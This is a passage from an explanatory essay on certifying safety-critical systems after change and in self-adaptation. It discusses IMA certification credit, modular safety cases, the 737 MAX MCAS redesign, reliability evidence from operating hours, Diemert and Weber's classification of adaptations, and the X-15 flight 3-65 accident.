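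EASA considers such letters "not feasible" within its legal system, and rejects the American letters for reusable software for the same reason. A manufacturer cannot transfer formal credit from one aircraft's certificate to another's. It can reuse the underlying evidence, and EASA may agree to a less extensive demonstration, but the manufacturer remains fully responsible for showing that the evidence applies.

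Formal credit comes only from a European TSO authorisation. An authorisation for a platform covers only Task 1. An authorisation for a platform with its applications can cover Tasks 1 to 3 if the product is "closed", meaning that nobody can add to it. If the product is "open" and a manufacturer adds an application, the credit for the platform and the unaffected applications remains valid, but the manufacturer must verify the new application and repeat the affected integration work. Even a closed product may be unsuitable for a given aircraft, so the installer must check it against that aircraft's safety requirements.

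The FAA has proposed moving to the European model in *Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA)*, a draft replacement for the 2013 circular that closely follows EASA's text. The draft describes three routes to credit: building up evidence within a project, reusing evidence from an earlier one, and obtaining a TSO authorisation. It does not include acceptance letters as a route. According to the trade association ARSA (2026), the draft was issued on 4 May 2026 and comments were due by 29 May. By late November the draft was no longer listed in the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Advisory Circulars (ACs) Open for Comment*, which may mean only that the comment period had ended.

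Under both the 2013 circular and the draft, the aircraft applicant has to show that the parts work together. The draft would mainly change how a supplier obtains formal recognition for its part.

### Dividing the safety argument

DO-297 shows how to reuse evidence, but a manufacturer that relies on a safety case also has to reuse the argument. This is difficult if the case is one long document in which any claim may depend on any other. In Britain, the Industrial Avionics Working Group, a consortium that included BAE Systems and General Dynamics, tried dividing the safety case into modules. *The Who, Where, How, Why and When of Modular and Incremental Certification*, by Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues, describes the method and the trial.

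The member companies wanted the cost of recertifying a change to depend on the size of the change. They had found that, for all but the most trivial changes, it depended on the size and complexity of the system, and that for many changes it approached or exceeded the cost of the original certification.

Each argument module covers part of the design. It makes some claims public, for other modules to rely on, and keeps the rest of its reasoning private. The public claims concern what the software guarantees and what it depends on. For example:

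A guarantees G₁, provided that D₁ holds.

B guarantees G₂, provided that D₂ and D₃ hold.

If G₁ is enough to satisfy D₂, the two modules together guarantee G₂ provided that D₁ and D₃ hold. Other modules must then satisfy D₁ and D₃, and so on along the chain. (This reasoning can fail when the chain is circular, a problem for the theory of contracts.) Most modules about software or hardware contain no claim about safety. The safety argument appears only when someone joins the modules and connects their guarantees to the system's hazards.

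How modules are joined affects how much work later changes take. If module A's argument cites a particular claim in module B, anyone who rewrites that claim has to edit A as well. The group instead put the connection in a separate agreement, which it called a safety case contract. A cites the agreement, which identifies the claim in B that supports A and gives the reason it is sufficient. When B changes, engineers may need to revise only B and the agreement, provided the new B still guarantees what A needs.

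The group also tried to draw module boundaries that would contain expected changes. It listed possible events in the aircraft's life, such as new requirements from the air force or hardware going out of production, and selected a manageable number based on their likelihood, size, frequency and relation to safety. If engineers expect to replace a display processor every few years, they should keep claims about that processor together so that replacing it affects few other modules. The group found many trade-offs in which a boundary that suited one change was a poor choice for another.

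### What the British trial showed

With funding from the Ministry of Defence, the group built a modular safety case for the mission computer software of a military aircraft that the ministry was buying. The aircraft's developers were writing a conventional safety case at the same time, so the project could test the method at full scale without making the aircraft's approval depend on it.

Fenn and colleagues concluded that a modular case was feasible for this type of computer, which already had a modular design. But as the number of modules grew, the connections between them obscured the main argument. The group therefore placed modules inside larger ones and hid them from the rest of the case, which made the case easier to follow.

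The trial covered only the first step, building the modular case, and the process for handling changes was still under development. It therefore did not show that incremental certification saves money, and the lower cost of change remained an expectation. Identifying all the guarantees and dependencies also added an initial cost, which the later savings on a small system might never cover.

A greater concern is whether the engineers found all the dependencies. They identified them by hand from an existing design, which the group considered adequate for the level of assurance this software needed, though it wanted a more formal method for higher-risk systems. An omitted dependency is the kind of overlooked interaction Rushby describes. It would undermine the whole scheme, because a later change could violate it without affecting any recorded agreement.

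### An upgrade in Sweden

Researchers at Linköping University and the avionics company Saab Avitronics applied their method to a change in a system that measures altitude. In *Demonstration of a Formal Method for Incremental Qualification of IMA Systems*, Elmqvist, Nadjm-Tehrani and colleagues replaced one component and checked whether the system was still safe.

Three air data computers turn pressure readings into altitudes. Software selects one computer as the main source for two altitude functions, which correct the value for the aircraft's speed and acceleration. A voter compares their results and chooses an output. It also receives an altitude directly from the third computer over a backup link. The required property, φ, is that the system never sends out an altitude wrong by more than 10 metres.

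The researchers modelled the components in Scade, a design tool for critical software, and considered three faults: a false pressure reading into the first two air data computers (F₁), a stuck value on its way to one altitude function (F₂), and a false value on the backup link (F₃). The direct way to check a fault F that affects component M₁ is to model everything at once and ask whether

F ∘ M₁ ‖ M₂ ‖ … ‖ Mₙ ⊢ φ,

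where F ∘ M₁ means M₁ receiving the faulty input. This soon becomes too large for automatic checking, and engineers have to repeat it after every change.

Instead, they gave each component a safety interface, which lists the single and double faults it can tolerate and what it needs from the other components to tolerate them. A tool generates the interface from the component's model. Engineers then check that the other components meet those needs, and that the affected component still meets theirs despite its faulty input. This replaces the large check with *n*² smaller ones. If each check covers an ordered pair of components, a system of ten needs a hundred checks, and replacing one component means redoing only nineteen.

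With a simple voter, the system tolerated F₂ or F₃ alone but not F₁, presumably because a false pressure reading can reach both altitude functions, which then agree on the wrong altitude. It tolerated no pair of faults, not even F₂ with F₃. With a more fault-tolerant voter, it tolerated F₁, F₂, or F₃ alone. The team then generated code, ran it on a shared computer alongside software that controlled the wing flaps, and injected the faults on a test rig. The faults that the system had tolerated in the analysis caused no harm on the rig either.

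This demonstration is better evidence for incremental methods than the British trial, though on a much smaller scale. The engineers reused their analyses of the unchanged components, but Elmqvist and colleagues do not report how much time this saved. They took the list of faults as given and left out timing faults, which matter a lot when programs share a processor. The demonstration covers the engineering but not the approval, since no authority granted credit for the result.

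### Parts without a vehicle

Under ISO 26262, the main standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, a supplier can develop a "safety element out of context", such as a microcontroller, before it knows which car will use it. The supplier assumes a use and a set of safety requirements, and designs the part to meet them. The carmaker must later confirm that the assumptions hold in its vehicle. If an assumption does not hold, somebody has to change the part or the car and assess the effects. These assumptions resemble the usage domain in aviation, but conformity with ISO 26262 is not itself a government approval.

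One objection to all these schemes is that nobody can judge complex software safe without considering the system around it. Rushby cites researchers who argue that even DO-178B is a standard for correct software, not safe systems, because it does not relate the software to the system's hazards. The British and Swedish teams both accept that safety is a property of the whole system. They claim only that a component can come with guarantees that someone else can use to argue that the system is safe.

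That answer is convincing if people can state the guarantees and assumptions completely. This is plausible for an operating system, where most of them concern memory, processor time and communication. It is much harder for software that recognises pedestrians. Whether a late detection is dangerous depends on the car's speed and brakes, the road, the weather and what the pedestrian does next, so the supplier's list of assumptions would have to describe most of the car and much of its surroundings.

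## Why does changing one part reopen the case for the others?

Changing one part of a system can invalidate evidence about unchanged parts, because that evidence relied on assumptions about the part that changed. Engineers therefore carry out a change impact analysis to work out what a change affects and how much of the old evidence they can keep. DO-297 and the British modular safety case both depend on this analysis.

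### Tracing a change

Suppose a carmaker updates a brake controller to make braking feel smoother. The old version reached full pressure 0.2 seconds after a command, and the new one takes 0.3.

The engineers first list every change in behaviour that another part, or a person, could notice. The list must include the extra delay, even though the update was only meant to improve the feel. They then trace who or what relies on that behaviour, including the cruise control, the automatic emergency braking and the driver, and check whether the assumptions of each still hold. The cruise control may tolerate a delay of 0.5 seconds and so be unaffected. But if the emergency braking assumes 0.2 seconds, that assumption is now false, and at 30 m/s (108 km/h) the car travels another 3 metres before the brakes reach full pressure.

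Finally, the engineers decide which evidence is no longer valid. The track tests of emergency stopping distances no longer count, nor does any argument that cites them. Tests of how well the camera recognises a stationary car still count, because they didn't involve the brakes. If the engineers compensate by making the emergency braking act earlier, that is another change, and they have to repeat the steps for everything that relies on the emergency braking. They can stop when they find no new broken assumptions.

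Fenn and colleagues planned for engineers to look up which guarantees and dependencies in the modular safety case were affected by a change, and to recertify only those. The trial also revealed changes that are easy to overlook because they do not start with the design, such as a new way of using the aircraft or a software tool becoming obsolete.

The procedure follows only recorded links. Nothing in the car relies on the traffic behind it, so an engineer tracing the brake controller's dependents would probably never consider that traffic. Yet a slower brake could make disturbances grow faster along a line of cars, as sensor delay did in the cruise control model.

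It is hard to record every dependency that matters. If a system has 50 of them, and engineers have an independent 98 per cent chance of recording each one, the chance that they record them all is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent. The omissions are also unlikely to be random. People tend not to write down assumptions that held for every earlier product, and a new kind of change can break those assumptions.

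### How MCAS gained authority

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. The aircraft was the latest version of a design the FAA first certified in 1967. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), an investigation by the Democratic majority staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, reports that Boeing listed 201 significant changes from the previous version, the 737 NG.

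One of them was a software function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). The redesigned MAX had larger engines and was more likely to pitch its nose up in certain conditions. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabilizer, an adjustable surface at the tail, to push the nose down. It activated based on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time.

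Boeing first intended MCAS for tight turns at high speed, which airline pilots rarely make. It would act only if both the angle of attack and the G-force were high. Test pilots then found that the aircraft also handled poorly near a stall at low speed. On 30 March 2016, about a year before certification, Boeing's managers approved a redesign.

The other main official source is the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. It reports that MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, and the times in the last row are calculated from that speed.

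| | Original design | After the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Where MCAS could act | High speed and high G-force | Also low speed and normal G-force |
| Largest movement per activation | 0.6° | 2.5° |
| Time needed for that movement | About 2.2 seconds | About 9.3 seconds |

In both accidents, a false reading of a high angle of attack activated MCAS. MCAS did not compare the two sensors' readings, so it responded to the false one by repeatedly pushing the nose down. On the first flight, operated by Lion Air, it activated more than 20 times while the pilots counteracted it.

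### The assumptions that no longer held

The redesign changed how far MCAS could move the stabilizer and when. Several earlier judgements depended on those two things, starting with how quickly pilots would respond. FAA guidance for test flights often allows one second for a pilot to recognise a malfunction and three more to react. Boeing assumed that airline pilots would manage the same. In four seconds, MCAS moves the stabilizer by

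4 × 0.27° = 1.08°,

which Boeing thought a pilot could overcome. Under the original design, a single activation would have stopped at 0.6° even if the pilot did nothing. After the redesign, it could continue to more than twice the 1.08°, so much more depended on the pilot being quick.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported the assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds. NASA research had found that working airline pilots took substantially longer, even for events they expected. In a simulator in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing cited this test in internal documents but, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, never told the FAA about it. The test took place before MCAS was redesigned, so the assumption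 was already doubtful for the earlier, weaker version.

Boeing also concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one, because the crew would return the stabilizer to its proper setting each time. This holds only if the crew undoes the whole movement. If they undid only 2° of each 2.5° movement, four activations would leave the stabilizer 2° out of position.

The formal safety analysis fell behind the design. Boeing analysed failures of MCAS using Revision C of its software requirements, which covered only high speeds. During flight testing, Revision D added low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the software after Revision C. Boeing had reasoned that high speed was the critical case, which makes some sense because a given movement of the stabilizer has more effect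 at high speed. But the permitted movement was now about four times as large, and MCAS could act soon after take-off, when a crew has little height in which to recover.

Boeing's analysis of angle-of-attack sensor failures also went wrong, because it covered only the worst case, in which one sensor is lost and the other gives false readings. Boeing already classed this case as catastrophic, so adding MCAS could not worsen the rating, and Boeing did not update the analysis. But false readings from a single sensor are much more likely than two simultaneous failures, and MCAS had made such readings far more dangerous.

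On the Lion Air flight, the false sensor reading also set off the stall warning and produced wrong airspeed and altitude displays, which divided the pilots' attention. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that MCAS had invalidated earlier assumptions about how crews would respond to such a sensor failure in some conditions. Boeing had carried those assumptions over from previous aircraft without formally validating them.

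Boeing had recorded some of its assumptions in separate "coordination sheets" rather than in its requirements database. The reviewers saw no obvious process for checking that the assumptions stayed valid as the design changed. Writing an assumption down does little good if nobody consults the document when the design changes.

Emails and minutes that the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure obtained show people relying on mistaken beliefs about the design. In December 2015, a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, another engineer assured a colleague that MCAS would shut down immediately if its sensor data were faulty, but it did not do so in either accident. A week later, participants in a meeting considered what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading were falsely high. They saw no need for a redesign, reasoning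 that other systems would also react and that the effect of MCAS was small in comparison. Boeing had approved the stronger version of MCAS almost three months before that meeting.

The FAA made at least one decision on outdated information. About three hours after Boeing's managers approved the redesign, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the pilot knew. Boeing says it repeatedly told regulators that MCAS now worked at low speeds, and that FAA staff saw this in flight tests. But the reviewers found that the certification plans and some of the safety documents still described the earlier version.

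### Judging a change apart from the aircraft

Boeing certified the MAX under the FAA's Changed Product Rule, which requires a manufacturer to show that the changed areas of a design, and any areas affected by the change, comply with the applicable regulations. The manufacturer need not reassess the rest. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the process, and that the process worked for discrete changes but did not adequately address the cumulative effects of changes, how systems work together, or the people who operate them.

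The angle-of-attack sensor is an example of this gap. Boeing had not changed it since the 737 NG, and MCAS did not affect it, so it was neither a changed area nor an affected one. But the sensor did affect MCAS. Members of the review therefore recommended that certification also cover areas that *affect* a change. In the brakes example, engineers would check both what the new controller relies on and what relies on it.

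They also recommended reversing the presumption, so that the whole aircraft counts as affected until the manufacturer shows otherwise. The depth of the assessment would then be proportional to the change's effect on the aircraft. This is a sensible response to what happened but partly circular, because engineers have to do some assessment of a change before they know how large its effect is.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure was harsher. It saw two crashes of a compliant aircraft within five months as clear evidence that the regulatory system was fundamentally flawed, and it put much of the blame on poor oversight. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought that extensive delegation can be safe if the authority stays engaged, but that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge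 it independently. The two explanations are compatible, because a rule requiring a wider analysis would have helped only if someone with an accurate description of MCAS had carried it out.

### What a failure-free record can establish

If analysis may miss the effects of a change, it is natural to look to operating experience instead. The difficulty is how much of it certification needs. Suppose that dangerous failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in *N* hours is e^(−λ*N*). The 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is the value of λ at which so long a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

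e^(−λ*N*) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 ÷ *N* ≈ 3/*N*.

If a system has run for 3,000 hours without failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is about one per thousand hours. The true rate may be much lower, but the record alone does not establish that. Supporting the target of 10⁻⁹ per hour for catastrophic failures would require about 3 billion failure-free hours, which is about 300 times the lifetime flying of the whole fleet in Rushby's derivation of the target.

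Changing the system weakens the bound, which strictly applies only to the version that ran for those hours. If a fleet of 1,000 aircraft each fly 250 hours a month and receive a software update every month, each version accumulates 250,000 hours before the next replaces it. This gives a bound of 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, about 12,000 times the target. The hours of all the versions could be added together, but this assumes that no update made the software more dangerous, which is what needs to be shown.

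Even an unchanged part may not keep the full value of its record. The chance that a sensor causes an accident is

P(false reading) × P(accident, given a false reading).

Angle-of-attack sensors were in use long before the 737 MAX. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites a CNN count of at least 216 reports since 2004 of such sensors failing or needing repair, replacement or adjustment. That history still helps estimate the probability that a sensor will fail. But the probability that a false reading will lead to an accident depends on how the rest of the aircraft responds to it, and earlier 737s did not have MCAS.

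A version of MCAS was already operating on a military tanker based on the Boeing 767, which was partly why Boeing's engineers did not regard the system as novel. But flight hours on the tanker were weak evidence about the MAX, because the tanker's version differed in ways that each made a false sensor reading less dangerous. It used at least two sensors, could not activate repeatedly in the same way and had less power to push the nose down, and pilots could deactivate it by pulling back on the control column.

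### How much can a replacement inherit?

*On reliability assessment when a software-based system is replaced by a thought-to-be-better one* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) offers a more careful option between keeping the whole record and discarding it. It uses Bayesian methods, in which a probability expresses how strongly an assessor believes something and changes as evidence arrives. Such methods normally need a starting belief about every possible failure rate, which is hard to justify. In a conservative treatment, the assessor states only a few beliefs that they can defend, and the calculation uses the least favourable set of probabilities that fits them.

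Suppose the old system's record makes an assessor 90 per cent confident that its failure rate is no higher than 10⁻⁷ per hour. If the assessor is certain that the new system is at least as good, they can have at least 90 per cent confidence in the new one too. If they are only 95 per cent sure of the improvement, the guaranteed confidence falls to

0.90 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.85,

because in the worst case the two doubts concern different possibilities and add up.

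Suppose the new system now runs for 100,000 hours without failure. Littlewood and colleagues show that taking the belief about the old system as the starting point for the new one, and updating it with these hours, gives optimistic results. This happens even when the new system is certain to be no worse than the old one, a condition that seems to make the method cautious.

To see why, suppose the old system's rate is either 10⁻⁷, with 90 per cent probability, or 10⁻⁵, with 10 per cent. If the same probabilities applied to the new system, the clean run would raise the confidence that it meets the 10⁻⁷ limit to

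(0.9 × e^(−0.01)) ÷ (0.9 × e^(−0.01) + 0.1 × e^(−1)) ≈ 0.96.

The increase occurs because a system with a rate of 10⁻⁵ would probably have failed during the run. But the improvement may have reduced that bad rate to just above the limit, say 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, and such a system would almost certainly survive 100,000 hours too. Replacing e^(−1) with e^(−0.011) in the calculation gives 0.90, so the clean run would add practically nothing. The new system is better than the old one, but reducing the bad rate without bringing it within the limit makes the remaining faults harder to detect.

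All of this assumes that the new system is at least as safe as the old one in the conditions where people will use it. The old system's operating record cannot establish that, so the assessor needs other evidence, usually including some from a change impact analysis. The assumption can easily be wrong, as it was with the MAX. The redesign of MCAS improved the poor handling that test pilots had found near a stall, but it also made a false sensor reading much more dangerous.

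Engineers can produce some evidence again after a change, so they don't have to ask whether the old evidence still applies. Rushby points out that static analysis, in which a tool examines a program without running it, can show that certain errors never occur. Engineers can run the tool again on the new version. But the properties it can establish are generally weak and may have little to do with what the system needs to do safely.

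### When is a local assessment enough?

Manufacturers can reasonably reply that most changes are small and well contained, and that reopening the whole case each time would do harm. If every correction is expensive to approve, manufacturers have a reason to save them up and release them together, which leaves known faults in service for longer. Fenn and colleagues hoped that incremental certification would reduce this need to batch changes.

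The reply is sound if engineers can argue about each module separately, isolate its interactions with the others and show that it does not interfere with them, to the level of confidence that the risk demands. For software on a shared computer, this requires partitioning. The changed part must also keep every guarantee that others rely on, including its timing, and must not rely on anything new unless engineers have checked that it can. Engineers must look separately for effects that reach other parts through the plant or the crew. The changed part must also stay within the conditions of use that the old evidence covered.

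Several small changes can also add up. The cruise control in the earlier example tolerated a brake delay of 0.5 seconds. If each update adds 0.1 seconds to the original 0.2, the first three are acceptable and the fourth is not, although it is no larger than the others. Engineers therefore have to compare each new version with the original assumption, not just with the version before it. (When many components update independently, as in AI agents, the number of combinations grows as well.)

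A corrected label on a maintenance screen could easily meet these conditions, but the redesign of MCAS did not, because it gave the software more power over the aircraft, extended it to new conditions and relied more on the pilots. The amount of altered code would have been a poor guide to this difference, since Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds by adding values to a lookup table.

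## What goes wrong when a system changes itself in service?

Boeing's engineers had months to trace the effects of redesigning MCAS, but a self-adaptive system may change itself within seconds while carrying people. Software selects the change, and unless it also assesses the effects, they are not assessed until after the change is made.

### The adaptation loop

Designers usually divide a self-adaptive system into two parts. The managed system does the work, such as driving a delivery robot along a pavement, and the managing system adjusts the managed system's settings. *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Diemert and Weber, 2022) describes the usual way of building the managing system as a loop of four steps. The managing system monitors the robot and its surroundings, and analyses whether the robot is meeting its goals, such as two deliveries an hour. If it isn't, the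 managing system generates alternative configurations, plans how to reach the best one, and executes the change.

Monitoring can produce a wrong picture of the situation, most obviously when a sensor is faulty. A learning controller can also adapt wrongly when it is working well. As control improves, the error from which the controller learns shrinks until little remains but sensor noise, and it may start adjusting itself to the noise. Jacklin describes two remedies. Engineers can add a small, constant disturbance so that there is always something to learn from, but this makes control less steady. They can also stop the learning whenever the error is small, but it is difficult to verify by analysis that this works.

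Analysis and planning can lead to an unsafe configuration if the system's information about its situation is wrong or if its goal leaves out safety. A robot that falls behind on its deliveries might set its speed too high for a wet pavement.

Executing an adaptation can be dangerous even when the old and new configurations are both safe. Suppose setting P₁ must be high whenever setting P₂ is high. It is safe for both to be low or both to be high, but the software must raise P₁ first on the way up and lower P₂ first on the way back. Otherwise the system is briefly in a forbidden state. Diemert and Weber therefore call an adaptation safe only if all the configurations it can reach and all the transitions between them are safe.

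Repeated switching can cause trouble too. Imagine a controller that has to eliminate two errors, *x* and *y*, both of which start at 1. In each cycle, configuration A makes *x* twice the old *y* and sets *y* to zero. Configuration B makes *y* twice the old *x* and sets *x* to zero. The pairs (*x*, *y*) then develop as follows:

A, A: (1, 1) → (2, 0) → (0, 0)

B, B: (1, 1) → (0, 2) → (0, 0)

A, B, A, B: (1, 1) → (2, 0) → (0, 4) → (8, 0) → (0, 16)

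Configurations A and B each eliminate both errors in two cycles when used alone, but alternating between them doubles the remaining error every cycle. An analyst who examined each configuration separately would not find this problem.

Finally, the adaptation and the controller can work against each other. Rushby, in *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, points out that they share one task and can get in each other's way. In a very simple model, a controller that corrects an error *e* once per cycle leaves an error of

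(1 − *bk*)*e*,

where *k* is the gain, or how strongly the controller responds, and *b* is how much effect the response has on the plant. At high altitude, where thin air makes an aircraft's control surfaces weak, *b* might be 0.1, and a gain of 10 removes the error in one cycle. If the aircraft descends until *b* is 0.25 and the gain is still 10, the factor becomes −1.5. Each correction then overshoots, and the error grows by half every cycle. The adaptation has to reduce the gain before the oscillation becomes dangerous. But Wilkinson and colleagues note that in many designs, tuning the adaptation to act quickly makes it less stable. (A newer design, L1 adaptive control, aims to avoid this compromise.) The pilot is also reacting to the same error, so slow adaptation can clash with the pilot's corrections.

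### Four types of adaptation

Diemert and Weber classify adaptations by whether they affect safety-critical functions and whether the safety case must change in service. Their example is an imaginary water heater, which is in a hazardous state if the water leaving it exceeds 90°C for more than two seconds. The managing system adjusts the gains of the heater's controller so that the water reaches a newly raised target temperature within 60 seconds.

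| Type | Version of the heater | What the safety case must show |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Non-interference | A separate safety monitor cuts the power and closes a valve if the water gets too hot | The monitor is reliable, and the adaptation cannot affect it |
| I. Static assurance | The heater chooses among ten configurations, all safe in every permitted condition | The heater uses only these ten, each is safe, and so is switching |
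| II. Constrained assurance | Each of the ten is safe only for certain temperatures and flow rates of incoming water | As for Type I, but within those limits; also, the incoming water meets the current limits, and the heater can cope if it stops doing so (or this is very unlikely) |
| III. Dynamic assurance | The heater creates new neural networks to control itself, and tests them in simulation | The tests are suitable, the heater rejects networks that fail them, and evidence gathered in service continues to support safety |

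For Types 0 and I, engineers can finish the safety case before the heater is delivered, but for Type II, the heater has to update part of it. Suppose a heater in a northern town starts with a cautious configuration. After measuring for a long time, it establishes that the incoming water consistently flows fast and stays below 2°C, and it switches to an aggressive configuration that is safe only under those conditions. It also records the new limits and the measurements in its safety case.

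The 2022 paper requires each Type II adaptation to tighten the limits. If taken literally, this rule would prevent the heater from returning to its cautious configuration in spring. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) restates the classification and treats ever-tighter limits as a special case, Type IIb, an approach that seems more practical.

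Under Type III, there are too many possible networks for engineers to check beforehand, so the heater tests each candidate on simulated scenarios. Once a network is in use, the heater measures how long the water stays within 5 per cent of the limit (above 85.5°C). If that time exceeds a threshold, such as 60 seconds in an hour, the heater resets its controller. The measurement restarts with each new network, so a heater that adapts often will never build up a long record for any of them.

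A system can learn and still be Type I, for example if its learning algorithm only chooses among ten verified configurations. Diemert and Weber argue that such an algorithm can affect only performance, not safety. This is true only if every sequence of switches is safe, as the example of A and B shows. The required argument about switching would therefore have to cover even the fastest and strangest sequences the algorithm could produce.

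Diemert and Weber acknowledge that one hypothetical heater is not enough to validate the classification, and that they would probably recommend the separate monitor for a real heater. The other types matter for machines that can't be made safe by something as simple as cutting the power.

### The loss of X-15 flight 3-65

The X-15 was an American rocket-powered research aircraft that made 199 flights between 1959 and 1968. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* reports that the pressure of the oncoming air ranged from nearly zero to about 1,889 pounds per square foot, so a gain that suited one part of a flight could be quite wrong for another. The third X-15 had an adaptive controller, the MH-96, that adjusted its gains automatically and turned on small thrusters where the air was too thin for the control surfaces to work.

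On 15 November 1967, this aircraft broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues call this the only aerospace accident to have killed crew on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system, in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (2014). The times below come from Barshi, Statler and Orr's *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, a presentation based on the same NASA review.

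| Minutes and seconds after launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:00 | An experiment's motor begins to arc, disturbing the aircraft's electrical system |
| 1:21 | Adams reports computer and instrument malfunction lights |
| 1:27 | He switches his main attitude display to a special precision mode |
| 1:33–1:53 | He rocks the wings for an experiment, and the nose starts drifting to the right |
| 2:44 | The aircraft passes its highest point, at about 261,000 feet |
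| 2:58 | He takes direct control of the thrusters with a separate stick |
| 3:46 | The electrical disturbance ends |
| 3:54 | He reports a spin |
| 4:23 | The aircraft leaves the spin and enters an inverted dive |
| 4:30 | The MH-96 begins driving the control surfaces rapidly back and forth |
| 4:47 | The aircraft begins to break up |

The motor belonged to a wingtip probe that had never operated on a high-altitude flight. Managers had not required tests of such equipment under flight conditions because they did not consider it "flight critical". But the probe shared the aircraft's electrical system, so it could affect flight-critical equipment.

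The final oscillation was a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation that neither dies away nor grows without limit. The MH-96 had a known tendency to enter one when its gain was at or near the maximum. The control surfaces were moving through their full range at their top speed of 26 degrees per second. NASA had already encountered problems with the limited speed of the actuators that move these surfaces while developing the system on the ground.

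Barshi and colleagues conclude that the electrical disturbance precipitated the accident and that the loads from the oscillation destroyed the aircraft. The flight data support both conclusions well. The reason Adams let the nose drift so far is less clear. His display showed different information in its two modes, and the evidence suggests that he later responded to the precision mode as if it were the normal one. He also seems to have forgotten to disengage the MH-96 when he took direct control.

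The original accident board speculated that Adams was prone to vertigo and, according to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*, recommended screening future X-15 pilots for it. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation affected how Adams flew the climb or the experimental manoeuvres, but this does not rule out disorientation in the minute before the spin.

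Barshi and colleagues attach more importance to the lack of warning. Ground staff saw erratic data for several minutes and knew about the malfunction lights, but the flight controller kept telling Adams that he was doing well. They think the aircraft would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted the mission, and that disengaging the MH-96 would probably have prevented the oscillation. These are reasonable judgements about what might have happened.

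Adaptive control was only partly to blame for the X-15 crash. The aircraft was already in a spin before the oscillation started. It came out of the spin, but seven seconds later the MH-96 removed any remaining chance of recovery. Most of this sequence is missing from Rushby's slides, which attribute the crash simply to adaptive control, and from a caption on Edwards Air Force Base's *X-15 in flight*, which quotes a NASA report that blames a "stable, albeit non-robust adaptive controller".

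Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, reproduced the aircraft's anomalous behaviour in a simulation that included a detailed model of the MH-96. They then used later advances in control theory to design an adaptive controller for the X-15 that they could prove correct. Their work suggests that the weakness lay in this early design rather than in adaptation itself. But a proof about the controller would not have covered the arcing motor or the confusing display.

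### What happens to software assurance

The MH-96 adjusted only a few gains. Controllers that learn more cause wider problems for assurance because they conflict with the assumption, which Bhattacharyya and colleagues found throughout civil aviation, that a system is finished.

Jacklin divided the guidance in DO-178B into 25 topics and marked only six as more difficult for adaptive software. The six mostly concern specifying what the software should do and testing whether it does it. Developers can write coding standards, keep records and report problems as before.

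Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that the principal problem is writing correct and complete requirements, since DO-178C takes them as given. Engineers can require a conventional controller to remain stable by a stated margin, calculated from a model of the aircraft. If the controller learns its model in flight, there is no fixed model from which to calculate the margin. If its purpose is to handle damage, the requirements would have to describe the damage, which can take endlessly many forms.

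Measures of test coverage also become much less informative. They show how thoroughly tests have exercised the program's code, but a learning controller runs the same code whatever it has learned, and its behaviour depends on the learned values. If ten learned parameters can each take ten values, there are 10¹⁰ combinations, and testing one per second would take about 317 years. Engineers would need a way to sort combinations that behave alike into a manageable number of groups, and a way to measure how many groups they had tested. Wilkinson and colleagues reported in 2016 that neither technique was known.

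When a configuration is fixed, an authority can normally assume that the software in service is the software it examined. Jacklin did not count configuration management among the harder topics, presumably because the code doesn't change. But an inspector can no longer tell from the software's version number how an aircraft will behave, because the number doesn't show what the aircraft has learned. Rushby (2008), in *How Do We Certify For The Unexpected?*, describes adaptive systems as the extreme case of "delayed binding", the trend towards settling the final form of flight software later and later.

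For the same reason, a test may not be repeatable. The controller may learn something the first time testers run a manoeuvre that changes the result the second time. Testers can restore the earlier values before each run, but then they have tested the controller only from that starting point. Wilkinson and colleagues add that what the software has learned can make its longest running time harder to establish, which matters if other functions share the processor.

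Some developers said that existing methods could satisfy all of DO-178B. Jacklin agreed that the developers could produce the required documents, but said that DO-178B does not provide a way to measure whether the plans in those documents are adequate. Authorities would normally judge that by precedent, but there was no precedent for adaptive systems.

Wilkinson and colleagues thought that adaptive systems could be certified without major changes to the regulations. Developers would first establish the safety properties of the whole system, such as limits on what the controller may learn, and then rely more on mathematical analysis and less on testing. They admitted that some of the necessary tools did not exist. Rushby proposed a deeper change, which was to check that code preserves safety instead of checking that it matches its specification. An adaptive program might preserve safety without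 behaving in one prescribed way.

### The cost of forbidding adaptation

Refusing to certify adaptive systems also carries a safety risk. A controller that relearns how to fly a damaged aircraft might save people whom a conventional controller could not. Wilkinson and colleagues say that in some situations adaptation may be the only way to keep an aircraft stable. Jacklin agrees about the potential benefit, but warns that a controller able to change so rapidly could make an undamaged aircraft unflyable if it malfunctioned.

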